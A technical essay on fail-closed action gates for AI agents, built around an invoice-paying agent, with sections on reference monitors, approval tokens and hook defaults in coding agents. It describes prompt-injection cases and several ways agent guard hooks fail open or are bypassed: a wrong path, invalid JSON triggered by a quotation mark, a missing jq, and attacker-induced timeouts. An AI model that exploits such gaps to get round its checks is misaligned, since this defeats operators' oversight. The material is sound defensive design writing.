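# Fail-closed action gates for AI agents, and what a compromised gate can do when signing keys and audit sit outside it

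## Gates, keys and logs: the parts of the system

An action gate checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a payment or a file deletion, before it takes effect. An AI agent here means a program in which a language model picks the next step and calls outside tools to carry it out, such as a mail server, a database or a bank's payment interface. The gate sits between the model and the tools, and either allows each call or refuses it. Security texts usually call this kind of component a policy enforcement point.

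When a gate cannot complete a check, it can either refuse the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Whoever installs the gate has to choose between these. They also have to decide where to keep the cryptographic keys that turn the gate's approval into something a bank will accept, and where to keep the records of what the gate did. The location of the keys and records matters most if an attacker takes over the gate.

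### One payment from start to finish

A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads a shared mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order and pays through the bank's interface. One morning it opens a $4,000 invoice from a packaging supplier.

At this point the model has produced only a structured text request that names a tool, a destination account, an amount and an invoice number, and no money has moved. The software that runs the model passes the request to the gate, which compares it with facts that did not come from the model. The gate checks that the supplier is on the approved list, that the account number matches the company's own supplier records regardless of the number printed on the invoice, that $4,000 is within the limit, and that the company has not already paid this invoice.

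If the request passes, the gate sends the payment details to the signer, the service that holds the private key for approvals. The signer may run on the same machine as the gate or elsewhere, and its location strongly affects what an attacker who controls the gate can do. The signer returns an approval token, a signed statement that this exact payment may go through once before a stated time. The bank interface is the resource in this example, the system where the action takes effect. It checks the signature and the expiry time, marks the token as used and moves the $4,000. A record of the request and the decision goes to a log, which a separate party runs in this example so that someone who breaks into the gate cannot simply erase the evidence.

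The example assumes that the bank interface refuses any payment without a valid token, but many real interfaces accept any call that carries a valid credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, observes that a check at the service itself often identifies only the credential holder, not the people and programs behind the call. If a company's bank doesn't check tokens, the company could put a small payment service in front of the bank to check tokens itself, provided that only this service holds the bank credential.

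### Why the check sits outside the model

Writing the payment rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model, would be easier, but the model has no separate channel for them. Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that the system prompt, stored memory and tool outputs all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which it operates. If a line in an invoice claims the finance director's authority, the model receives it as more tokens in that sequence, chosen by whoever wrote the invoice. Planting such text is called prompt injection.

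The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two cases that also apply to a payment agent. In the first, a user asks the agent to confirm a refund and move the same sum to savings, but planted instructions to disregard earlier commands lead it to pay a bill instead. In the second, a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a planted "correction" supplies a false total. This case is harder to spot because the agent picks the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount.

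Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a gate outside the model that applies fixed rules to each call and takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims. On a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, the gate cut the share of the agent's state-changing calls (such as cancelling a booking) that broke the policy to 2.6%, from 66.3% when the policy was only in the prompt. In a retail version, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% depends on a strict reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The paper is a company's preprint about its own system, though the airline result held up on a second, unrelated model.

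Their banking test is closer to the invoice case. Planted instructions succeeded in 46.5% of trials without a defence and in none of the 288 trials with the gate. The gate allowed payments only to parties whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. It therefore refused the attacker's account, but it also refused a legitimate task, paying a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill file. In 8 of the 288 trials, the agent diverted the planted payment to a payee already in the history, which the gate allowed. A company with a similar gate can expect it to refuse a new supplier's first invoice until a person adds the supplier to the records.

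Prompts can prevent many failures. In Leong's trials, planted text pushed models towards deleting files, but failures mostly disappeared under a prompt that explicitly forbade deletion, occurring in 1.76% of 7,500 trials across 15 models. Surapani and colleagues likewise accept training and prompting as a first filter that leaves the gate less to do. But they object that an attacker can keep trying, and a single success can cause an irreversible action. If an attack works one time in fifty, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can easily send another invoice.

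### The reference monitor

The idea behind the gate goes back at least to 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers shared by people with different security clearances. Any of these users might be hostile and might write programs to attack the machine from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is in effect a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

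A working reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case. Anderson's companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates this with being capable of proof.

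Anderson described a real system that met none of the three requirements. On the HIS 635, a mainframe with the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check for most of the operating system, including the parts that worked on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Penetration exercises had already shown that the operating system could not protect itself.

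For the invoice agent, "always invoked" means that the agent has no other route to the money, such as a bank password in its files or a browser already logged in to the bank's website. "Tamper-proof" covers the gate's code and rules and the supplier records it consults. If the agent can edit those records, it can add an attacker's account, and a payment to that account will pass the gate's check even though the code and rules are intact. A short list of fixed rules meets the size requirement better than a second language model that judges the first.

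Short rules can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and it converted "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication. Anderson's model also has gaps, since it depends on the hardware working properly and on other measures to identify users and protect communication lines.

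### Deciding and enforcing

In security texts, a policy decision point is the component that determines whether a payment may go ahead, and a policy enforcement point is the one that stops it if it may not. One program can do both, as the gate in the example does when it judges a request and then holds it back. Many companies have only a decision point. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, describes firms that can score risk and flag anomalies but have no enforcement point in the live workflow, so the workflow continues regardless.

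Enforcement closer to the resource is harder to bypass but has less information about the task. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that opens a meeting invitation containing a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A guard next to the model can block the email, but a helper agent that calls the mail tool directly bypasses it. A check at the mail service covers every message, but it can tell only that the credential is valid and the recipient is external, which is also true of much ordinary mail.

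The approval token is meant to provide both. The gate has access to the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier records, so the decision is made there. The bank interface receives an account and an amount, and it only has to refuse any request without a valid token, not repeat the gate's checks. Whether the gate is "always invoked" therefore depends on the bank enforcing that rule. Anyone who can obtain signatures can make payments, even without access to the gate.

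### Hashes, signatures and authentication codes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. Changing $4,000 to $40,000 in a payment record gives a completely different hash. Someone who saved the hash of a log yesterday can therefore check today whether anyone has altered yesterday's entries. But hashing involves no secret, so a forger who rewrites a record can also compute its new hash. The old hash is useful only if it is stored where the forger cannot reach it.

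A digital signature adds a secret. The signer has a pair of keys. With the private key it computes a signature over the payment details, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to those exact details:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

The public key can only verify signatures, so the bank can store it on an ordinary server. Copying it would not let a thief approve anything.

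A message authentication code does a similar job with one shared key. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes it and checks that the two match. This is fast and simple, but anyone who can verify a tag can also forge one. If the signer and the bank shared such a key, a thief could steal it from the bank server that verifies tags and use it to approve payments. Neither side could prove to an outsider which of them had made a given tag.

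Neither technique stops someone from sending a genuine approval twice, so the token in the example works once and expires. A signature proves that somebody used the private key on this message, not that the payment was a good idea. Surapani and colleagues consider how to prove that a person intended the particular result an unsolved problem. Leong's experiments with a monitor outside the model show the same limit. In 31 of 42 trials, a party with a valid token still caused the deletion of files that the token covered. The monitor did reject all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, but Leong describes this as a test that the code works, not an estimate of how it would fare against an adaptive attacker.

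An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. A gate running inside one could hold a signing key that the server's administrators never see. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware or its vendor, that identifies the program running in an enclave. A bank or a signer can check that statement before trusting anything the program sends.

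### A failed gate and a compromised gate

A gate can fail because its process runs out of memory, the network drops, or the database of supplier records stops answering halfway through a check. In the last case the gate is still running, so its code determines what happens next. A gate that fails closed treats the missing answer as a refusal. If nobody has specified that behaviour, the outcome depends on what the programmer happened to write, and the ISACA article warns that the control then becomes a new point of failure. If the gate has stopped altogether, the payment in the example still does not go through, because the bank interface rejects payments without a token and there is no token unless the gate requests one.

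A compromised gate is one whose behaviour an attacker controls. Because the gate's own code carries out the fail-closed rule, the attacker may have removed the rule, or it may still be there but never take effect because the gate detects no fault. For example, the gate receives a request to pay a supplier $4,000, replaces the supplier's account with the attacker's, and requests a signature. If the signer signs whatever the gate submits, the bank receives a valid token for the altered payment.

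Anderson described the same confusion in 1972. Shared computers offered limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack, but they were easily mistaken for secure because they already had to protect the operating system from users' faulty programs. A crash is also usually easier to notice than a compromise. Suppliers call about unpaid invoices after a crash, whereas a compromised gate can answer every request on time and pay nearly everyone correctly.

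## The case for blocking actions when the gate fails

A check that the gate cannot finish gives no evidence of whether the payment is good or bad. The case for refusing the payment anyway starts from the older question of what a system should do with a request that no rule covers.

### Fail-safe defaults

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder describe the principle of "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper on the design of shared computers. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and lists the conditions under which it is allowed. The alternative is to allow access by default and list the exceptions.

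They gave two reasons. First, designers of a large system will overlook some files and users, and it is safer if nobody can reach whatever the designers overlooked. Second, mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission, because they tend to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

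Suppose a faulty export empties the company's supplier list overnight. If the list contained approved suppliers, the gate refuses every payment the next morning, and the accounts department soon hears about it. If it contained blocked suppliers, the gate allows every payment, including those it should block, and nothing looks wrong.

This is only a tendency, because some errors make a permission rule too generous. If a clerk types a limit of $40,000 instead of $4,000, no refusal will expose the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder were also writing about requests that no rule permits, whereas a gate failure leaves the rules unevaluated. But the principle extends easily to that case, because a crashed gate has not given the explicit permission that a payment needs.

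### What an attacker gains from a failure

If gate failures were rare and random, failing open would cost little. Suppose the check misses 2% of fraudulent payments and fails to finish on 0.1% of all requests. The share of fraudulent payments that get through is then:

fail open: 0.02 × 0.999 + 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

fail closed: 0.02 × 0.999 ≈ 2.0%

But an attacker can choose when the failures happen. An invoice with thousands of line items might push the check past its time limit, and a flood of requests might overload the supplier database. If the attacker can make every check on their own invoices fail, the first figure rises to 100% and the second drops to zero. A gate that fails open would then let those invoices through without applying its rules.

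A gate that fails closed still lets an attacker stop payments. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, accept this limit in their design, where the checker may block work whenever its evidence is incomplete. For supplier invoices, a late payment is usually a smaller loss than a stolen one, but the relative losses differ for other kinds of action.

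### Eight failures and the response to each

A general instruction to fail closed is not enough, because the gate has to recognise each kind of failure before it can refuse.

- The policy service is unreachable. Some gates fetch their rules from another server. If it does not answer, the gate refuses, and it does not fall back on a looser built-in rule.
- The check times out. The gate refuses and discards any answer that arrives later. A retry should carry the same request identifier, so that the company does not pay twice. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, an exact retry gets the stored result, and the checker rejects a reused identifier with different contents.
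- The gate crashes. It can no longer refuse anything, so whatever is waiting for its answer must treat silence as a refusal.
- The request is malformed. The gate refuses and does not guess. An amount written as "4.000" means four in some countries and four thousand in others.
- The tool or a field is unknown. If the bank adds an optional field for a second beneficiary, a gate that ignores unfamiliar fields would approve the part it can read and pass on the rest. It should refuse the whole request.
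- The policy is stale. The company may have removed a supplier this morning while the gate still holds yesterday's rules. The gate fetches the current rules and starts the check again.
- A fact is missing. If the supplier's record has no account number, the gate refuses until someone supplies it.
- The log is unavailable. The gate refuses, because otherwise an attacker could disable the log first and make payments afterwards.

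A failed search and a search that finds nothing can give a program the same result, so missing facts are easy to mishandle. The blog post *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026) describes a script that scanned code before each commit, the step that saves a change to a project's history. The script got its list of patterns from a helper program. When the helper failed, it returned nothing, which the script treated as an empty list, so it checked nothing and reported success. The helper worked or failed depending on which of three Python installations the machine used.

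The invoice gate could make the same mistake when it looks for earlier payments. An empty result might mean that the company has not paid the invoice, or that the query failed. The database should therefore return an explicit "search completed, 0 matches" when it finds no payments, and the gate should treat any response that doesn't confirm the search finished as a missing fact.

### A decision procedure with one way to allow

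The procedure below covers all eight failures. The two-second limit is only an example.

```
function decide(request):
    try, for at most 2 seconds:
        r = parse(request)          # error if malformed,
                                    # or if a tool or field is unknown
        policy = fetch_policy()     # error if unreachable
        if policy is not the current version:
            return REAUTHORIZE
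        facts = fetch_facts(r)      # error if a query fails
        if a fact the policy needs is missing:
            return INDETERMINATE
        if any rule fails:
            return DENY
        write_log(r, facts)         # error if the log is unavailable
        return ALLOW
    on any error or timeout:
        return INDETERMINATE

result = decide(request)
if result == ALLOW:
    ask the signer for an approval token
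```

The function returns ALLOW in only one place, after every check has succeeded. If the program crashes partway through, it never reaches the last two lines and never requests a token.

The comparison near the end matters as much as the checks. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle by testing for ALLOW. The test "if result is not DENY" would behave the same way as long as ALLOW and DENY were the only results, but it would also send actions to the signer when the result was INDETERMINATE, empty, or a new value added later.

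The result names come from Zhu and Wang, who study agents that set their own subgoals during a long task. In their example, an agent diagnosing a failed software release is allowed to select an unreviewed version and to direct customer traffic to the selected version. Doing both without a review in between puts unreviewed code in front of customers, so their checker compares each new subgoal with the whole task that a person approved, including the steps already taken.

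The checker returns DENY when it finds a definite violation. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last approval, it returns REAUTHORIZE, and the agent must wait for a fresh check. It returns INDETERMINATE when it cannot decide, for example because an observation is missing, a field is unknown, or the plan has too many possible orderings to examine. The operator can then supply better information or ask the person who approved the task, but may not treat INDETERMINATE as approval.

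Separate names for the refusals also help the people who handle them. A DENY on an invoice may mean attempted fraud, while an INDETERMINATE may only mean that a database needs restarting.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 48 pairs of cases, each with one legitimate and one unauthorised version. The checker prevented every forbidden outcome and let all 48 legitimate versions finish. They built the cases themselves, modelling half on public benchmarks, and each case has a small, fully specified set of possible outcomes. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a real payment agent would get stuck on INDETERMINATE.

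### Defaults in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach scripts called hooks that run at set points in a session. A hook that runs before a tool call can work as an action gate. Claude Code sends it the proposed call, and the hook returns its decision through its exit code or by printing JSON.

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, most failures of such a script do not stop the call by default. Since version 2.1.295, users can reverse this by setting `onFailure` to `"block"` on a hook that runs a command or contacts a web address.

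| What the hook does before a tool call | Blocks by default? | Blocks with `onFailure: "block"`? |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Exits with code 1 and no valid JSON | No | Yes |
| Never starts, for example because its path is wrong | No | Yes |
| Runs past its time limit (10 minutes unless the user changes it) | No | Yes |
| Exits with code 0 but prints invalid JSON | No | Yes |
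| Exits with code 0 and prints nothing, or only plain text | No | No |

A call that the hook does not block may still have to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules. Contrary to the defaults, some failed hooks do block the call on Windows machines without Git Bash, a command-line program. Hooks written as functions in Anthropic's developer kit also block the call when they exceed their time limit.

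Exit code 1 is the most likely to mislead, because programs conventionally use it to signal failure. If a programmer follows that convention and has a hook return 1 to reject a call, the call still goes ahead. An older version of Anthropic's documentation had the same rule that only code 2 blocks a call.

Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127* describes a bug, reported as issue 81458 on Claude Code's public tracker, in which eleven hooks failed to run a total of 6,865 times in one session while the tool calls went ahead. The configuration did not put quotation marks around the project's path, which contained a space, so the shell split the path in two and could not find the scripts. Each attempt ended with exit code 127, which usually means that a command was not found. Claude Code's hook menu can still list a hook that fails this way, because it shows which hooks the user has configured, not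 which have run.

The figures are secondhand, and Mercer is a pen name used by a company that sells tools for connecting agents to other services. But the mechanism matches Anthropic's documentation, which warns that a policy hook with a wrong path lets everything through.

Mercer suggests a small wrapper script that checks for the real hook and its dependencies and exits with code 2 if anything is missing. This handles a missing dependency, but if the wrapper's own path is wrong, the call still goes ahead. A script that never starts can't block a call, so Claude Code itself has to block it, which is what `onFailure` provides.

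The personal site *7 Common Hook Mistakes* describes the opposite accident. When a script has a syntax error, the Bash shell returns code 2, which Claude Code treats as an instruction to block. A typo inside a script can therefore stop every tool call, which is hard to miss, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted. A typo in the script's path lets every call through.

`onFailure` does not close the gap in the last row of the table. Anthropic's first example is a script that checks for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole directories. The script uses the program `jq` to extract the command from the request. On a machine without `jq`, the extracted text is empty, so the script finds no `rm -rf` and exits with code 0. Claude Code then treats the hook as having run normally without blocking the command. Anthropic tells users to install `jq` first, but a script meant as a gate should also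 exit with code 2 whenever the extracted text is empty.

A refusal can also get lost if the user's shell prints a greeting before the hook's JSON decision, because Claude Code then treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the decision. Exit code 2 avoids this because it does not depend on what the script prints.

A hook can also fail to run because its pattern doesn't match the tool's name. Suppose the invoice agent reaches the bank through a server named `payments`, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A hook set to match `mcp__payments` would never run, because Claude Code compares that text with each tool's full name and finds no exact match. The pattern has to be `mcp__payments__.*`. With the shorter pattern, `onFailure` isn't triggered, because the hook never runs and so never fails.

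The open default makes more sense for hooks that do not enforce security. Many hooks format code or send notifications, and a broken notification script is a poor reason to halt work. Anthropic has left users a similar choice about Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. Release notes for version 2.1.83 describe a new setting that makes Claude Code stop with an error if the sandbox cannot start. The notes indicate that without this setting, Claude Code would run without the sandbox. A company that uses these features as security controls has to find and change the defaults itself.

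### Similar failures in Cursor

Cursor, an AI code editor, also supports hooks. *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on Cursor's forum about version 2.5.17, describes a hook whose refusal had no effect because its JSON was invalid. The hook had copied the blocked command into its reply without escaping special characters, so an attacker could make the reply invalid and get past the block by putting a quotation mark in the command. A forum response, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed the fault and called failing open the wrong default for security hooks.

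In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user reports that the agent still read files and ran shell commands after they set Cursor's `failClosed` setting to true. The hook script returned a refusal when the user ran it by hand, so the user concluded that Cursor had never tried to start it. Another user reports in *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* that Cursor sometimes lost the output of very fast hooks when many calls ran at once, and then allowed commands that the hooks had refused.

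These are individual users' reports, and Cursor may have fixed the faults since. But all three hooks depended on the host program to start the script, read its output and act on it. A fail-closed setting in that program has no effect if a bug makes the program skip the code that applies it.

### The execution-finality draft

Das (2026) addresses that weakness in *Computation Is Not Authority*, a document posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The document proposes that two separate components check every consequential action. The first corresponds roughly to the gate and issues an authorisation for one exact action. The second, which Das calls the "finality sink", sits where the action takes effect and must verify the authorisation immediately beforehand. If a bug skips the first check, there is no authorisation, so the second component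 refuses the action. The bank interface in the invoice example does the same job as the second component.

Das requires both components to stop when they are uncertain. A timeout, a network failure or a missing cache entry must never count as permission. The gate may use stored rules for frequent, low-risk actions, but if they do not cover a request, it must refuse the request or run a fuller check. It must also commit a record of its validation before it releases the authorisation, or in the same step. A simple "allow = true" is not enough, because it does not tie the approval to a particular payment.

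Das also recommends that the finality sink itself check for revocation, to catch changes made after approval. If the company removes a supplier between the gate's decision and the bank transfer, the payment should fail even though its authorisation was valid when the gate issued it. Das requires the same check on every other route to the payment, such as the bank's website.

Das published working code with 58 tests, all of which passed. Several tests make the policy information unavailable or force a timeout, then confirm that a simulated refund does not go through. The tests show that the code follows its own rules in the cases its developer thought of, but they don't show that it would withstand an attacker.

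The draft is not a standard. Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, wrote it alone and seeks only "informational" status for it. It expires on 13 March 2027 unless someone replaces it sooner, and the IETF's notice says that such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. Das also has pending patent applications on related ideas, which a company would need to review before building the design.

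## The case for letting work continue, and a rule for choosing

A late supplier payment usually does little harm, but agents also do work where a refusal does a lot of harm. Refusals are also more common in long tasks than you would expect from a low failure rate.

### Small failure rates over long tasks

Suppose each check fails to finish 0.1% of the time, and the gate refuses whenever that happens. A single payment needs one check and goes through 99.9% of the time. An agent that reconciles a month of invoices might need 100 checks. If the failures are independent and the agent never retries, the chance that all of them finish is:

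0.999^100 ≈ 90.5%

Almost one task in ten therefore stops even though nothing is wrong with it. With 500 checks, only about 61% of tasks finish.

Retries fix much of this. If the gate repeats each failed check once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, both fail one time in a million and 99.99% of the 100-check tasks finish. But failures tend to cluster. The same 0.1% could be a single outage of about 43 minutes a month, during which an immediate retry would fail too. Most tasks would then have no failed checks, but every task running during the outage would stop.

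### When stopping does the damage

Some tasks are worse half done than never started. Suppose an agent is moving a company's supplier records to a new database. It has switched the invoice software to the new database but copied only half the records when the gate goes down. If the agent has to stop there, the software can find only half the suppliers. The agent can't reverse the move either, because that also needs the gate's approval.

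A refusal can also help an attacker. An agent that responds to break-ins might need to disable a stolen account or disconnect an infected server. Each blocked step gives the intruder more time, so an intruder who knows how the gate behaves has a reason to disable the gate first.

People also get rid of controls that stop them too often. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring human approval for every action on live systems makes agents nearly useless during incidents, because even routine diagnostic steps have to wait. He gives no figures, and his company sells software in this area, but some Cloudflare customers did remove a control that was stopping them. Cloudflare's network filters traffic for roughly 20% of websites, and when it failed in November 2025, several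 high-profile sites bypassed it to stay online. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, interviewed by Krebs on Security (2025), estimated that they did so for about eight hours.

If staff get fed up with a gate that fails closed and switch it off for one week a year, the company goes without checks 1.9% of the time. A gate that fails open, at the failure rate above, leaves it without checks 0.1% of the time. The comparison assumes that attackers neither cause the failures nor wait for them. This assumption was the weak point of failing open during the web's long use of it.

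### Certificate revocation in browsers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that ties the site's name to its public key. If a thief copies the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to ask the authority during the connection whether the certificate had been revoked, often through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, a browser could reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

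Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains in his ImperialViolet blog post *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why browsers chose soft-fail. Revocation queries sometimes got lost. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often used certificates on their login pages but blocked the servers that could confirm them, so a browser that hard-failed would have kept guests offline. Hard-fail would also have let anyone who knocked out a certificate authority's server take down the many websites that relied on it.

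Langley nevertheless considered soft-fail useless for browsing. An attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen certificate, and can usually block the status query from the same position. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker who could not block the query could often replay an old answer, because a signed "not revoked" reply stayed valid for days.

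He made an exception for signed programs that arrive by email. Someone who can send an email usually can't interfere with the recipient's network, so a soft-fail check still forces the attacker to do something much harder. Similarly, an action gate that fails open is much safer if the people who might submit a bad request can't interrupt the check.

Browsers have since moved most of the checking onto the user's computer. Chrome began downloading a list of important revocations. To hide a revocation from a user, an attacker must block every update to that list from the moment of revocation, whereas an online query only has to be blocked briefly during the attack. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, still generally leaves online checks off, though a company's administrators can enable them.

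Chrome's list covers about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Firefox downloads a compressed list of all the revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours, using about 300 kB of data a day. With that list on the computer, Firefox can nearly always tell whether a certificate has been revoked. This makes it easier to hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible", as Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* aims to do.

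Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly because the queries revealed which websites people visited (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). It now also offers certificates that last only 160 hours. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents these as a way to depend less on unreliable revocation.

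The invoice gate could use the same idea by keeping a signed copy of the supplier list for times when the database does not respond. This relaxes the rule that the gate must refuse when its information is out of date. If the company accepts copies up to an hour old, it might pay a supplier it removed 50 minutes earlier.

### Cloudflare's two outages

The November outage began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file then exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that handles web traffic. Visitors saw error pages, and core traffic took about three hours to recover, according to Cloudflare (2025).

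An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used Cloudflare to block likely bots therefore blocked many real people. So letting traffic continue also requires a sensible default value, because the next component may refuse requests based on that default.

The second outage, on 5 December, lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers were rolling out protection against a new vulnerability when they turned off an internal testing tool, which triggered an old bug. In its report on the outage, Cloudflare (2025) described its hard-fail logic as "incorrectly applied" and promised to replace it. Under the new logic, if a configuration file was corrupt, the system would log the error and either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would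 probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

After finishing this work in 2026, Cloudflare described a more selective policy. Its systems first try the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and bot detection fails open.

Both outages show that a faulty check can cause a lot of harm with no attacker involved. They are a weaker precedent for letting payments continue when a check fails, because most visits without a bot score are harmless and a site can still block a bot on its next visit, whereas a company may never recover a transferred $50,000. Turner also warned that criminals could see from public address records which sites had left Cloudflare and attack them while the filter was gone. One company he was working with had a huge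 increase in log entries but did not yet know how many were real attacks.

### Kubernetes sets the policy for each check

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a group of machines called a cluster, lets operators choose for each check whether requests continue when the check itself fails. Before it accepts a request to create, change or delete something, Kubernetes can consult an outside service called an admission webhook, which acts as a gate for the cluster. Each webhook has a `failurePolicy` that applies if the webhook returns an error or takes too long. `Fail`, the default, rejects the request, while `Ignore` lets it continue.

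Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* includes an example with two webhooks. One covers most requests and uses `Ignore`. The other covers changes to access rights and uses `Fail`, but exempts people who hold a "breakglass" permission for emergencies.

Some webhooks edit requests, for instance by filling in a missing setting. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises letting these fail open and having a separate check validate the final request. If the editing webhook is down, requests that were already correct still go through, and the later check rejects the rest.

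Gatekeeper, an add-on that enforces a company's policies in Kubernetes, uses `Ignore` by default. Its *Customizing Admission Behavior* page explains that the developers cannot know how each cluster operates or how often the webhook will be down. They rely on a later audit to find anything that got through. That is reasonable for a badly configured server, which someone can remove the next day, but not for a payment, which an audit can't reverse.

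Failing closed can also leave a cluster unable to recover on its own. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes what happens if an operator deletes every machine in the cluster, including those running Gatekeeper. Gatekeeper cannot restart until a new machine is added, but adding one requires Gatekeeper's approval. The operator can break this deadlock by deleting the webhook's configuration, which Kubernetes permits without calling any webhook.

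Venafi describes a similar accident during an upgrade of a development cluster. The policy webhook stopped responding, so part of the cluster's control software could not update one of its own settings and kept crashing. The machines then couldn't report that they were healthy, and Google's automatic repair system repeatedly destroyed and recreated them. Every team on the cluster lost service. The engineers deleted the webhook to recover, then restored it for only the two kinds of object that their policy covered, so it still enforced every rule.

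Agent gates can offer a similar choice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which blocks an action if any rule denies it. If no rule denies the action, FORGE allows it when a rule permits it and otherwise applies the operator's default. That default is for gaps in the rules, not for crashes, but the operator needs a way to choose in both cases.

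### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on three quantities:

- q is the chance that an action arriving during the failure is one the gate would have refused.
- H is the harm if that action goes ahead.
- D is the cost of delaying a legitimate action.

Letting the action through has an expected cost of qH. Blocking it costs D, but only if the action was legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − q)D. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

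qH > (1 − q)D

which is the same as q > D / (H + D).

| Action | H | D | Block once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a large payment | $50,000 | $20 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| Reading a web page | $5 | $1 | 1 in 6 |
| Disabling an account during a break-in | $200 | $20,000 | about 99 in 100 |

The dollar figures are illustrations. In the last row, a mistake locks an employee out for a while, but a delay leaves an intruder inside the company's systems, so the agent should carry on unless the request is almost certainly bad.

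The result in the payment row depends on who causes the failures. Suppose 1 in 10,000 payment requests is fraudulent. If failures happen at random, q is also 1 in 10,000, which is below the threshold. Allowing the payment costs an expected $5 and blocking it costs about $20, so under the rule even a $50,000 payment should go through.

Now suppose that attackers can make every check on their own requests fail, while legitimate checks still fail 0.1% of the time. Out of 10 million requests, 1,000 are fraudulent and all of those reach the failure. About 9,999 legitimate requests do too. Then:

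q = 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,999) ≈ 1 in 11

The expected cost of allowing a payment rises to about $4,500, while blocking one costs about $18. The agent could still read web pages, because q is 1 in 11, below the 1 in 6 threshold for blocking that action. Even attackers who can't cause an outage can raise q by sending their invoices during one they notice.

A company rarely knows q, and last year's fraud rate is a poor guide to an attack nobody has tried yet. For large payments, the threshold is so low that the company should block unless it has strong evidence that attackers can neither cause nor detect a failure. D also changes with time. A delay that costs $20 today might lose the company a supplier next week, so the company should revisit the choice during a long outage. Because the rule compares averages, a company that could not survive a single $50,000 loss should block even when continuing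 would cost less on average.

The estimate of H should reflect what the action can do, not just which tool it uses. Reading a web page is usually harmless, but an agent can leak customer records by putting them in the URL it requests.

### Ways to reduce the cost of blocking

The obvious remedy is a second gate, which helps most if it fails independently of the first. Two independent gates that each fail 0.1% of the time are both down one time in a million. Gates that share a power supply or a network switch can fail together, as Gatekeeper's developers warn. They can also share a bad configuration file, as Cloudflare's machines did, and an invoice designed to make one gate time out will probably do the same to the other. A new rule can also take longer to reach every gate when there are more of them.

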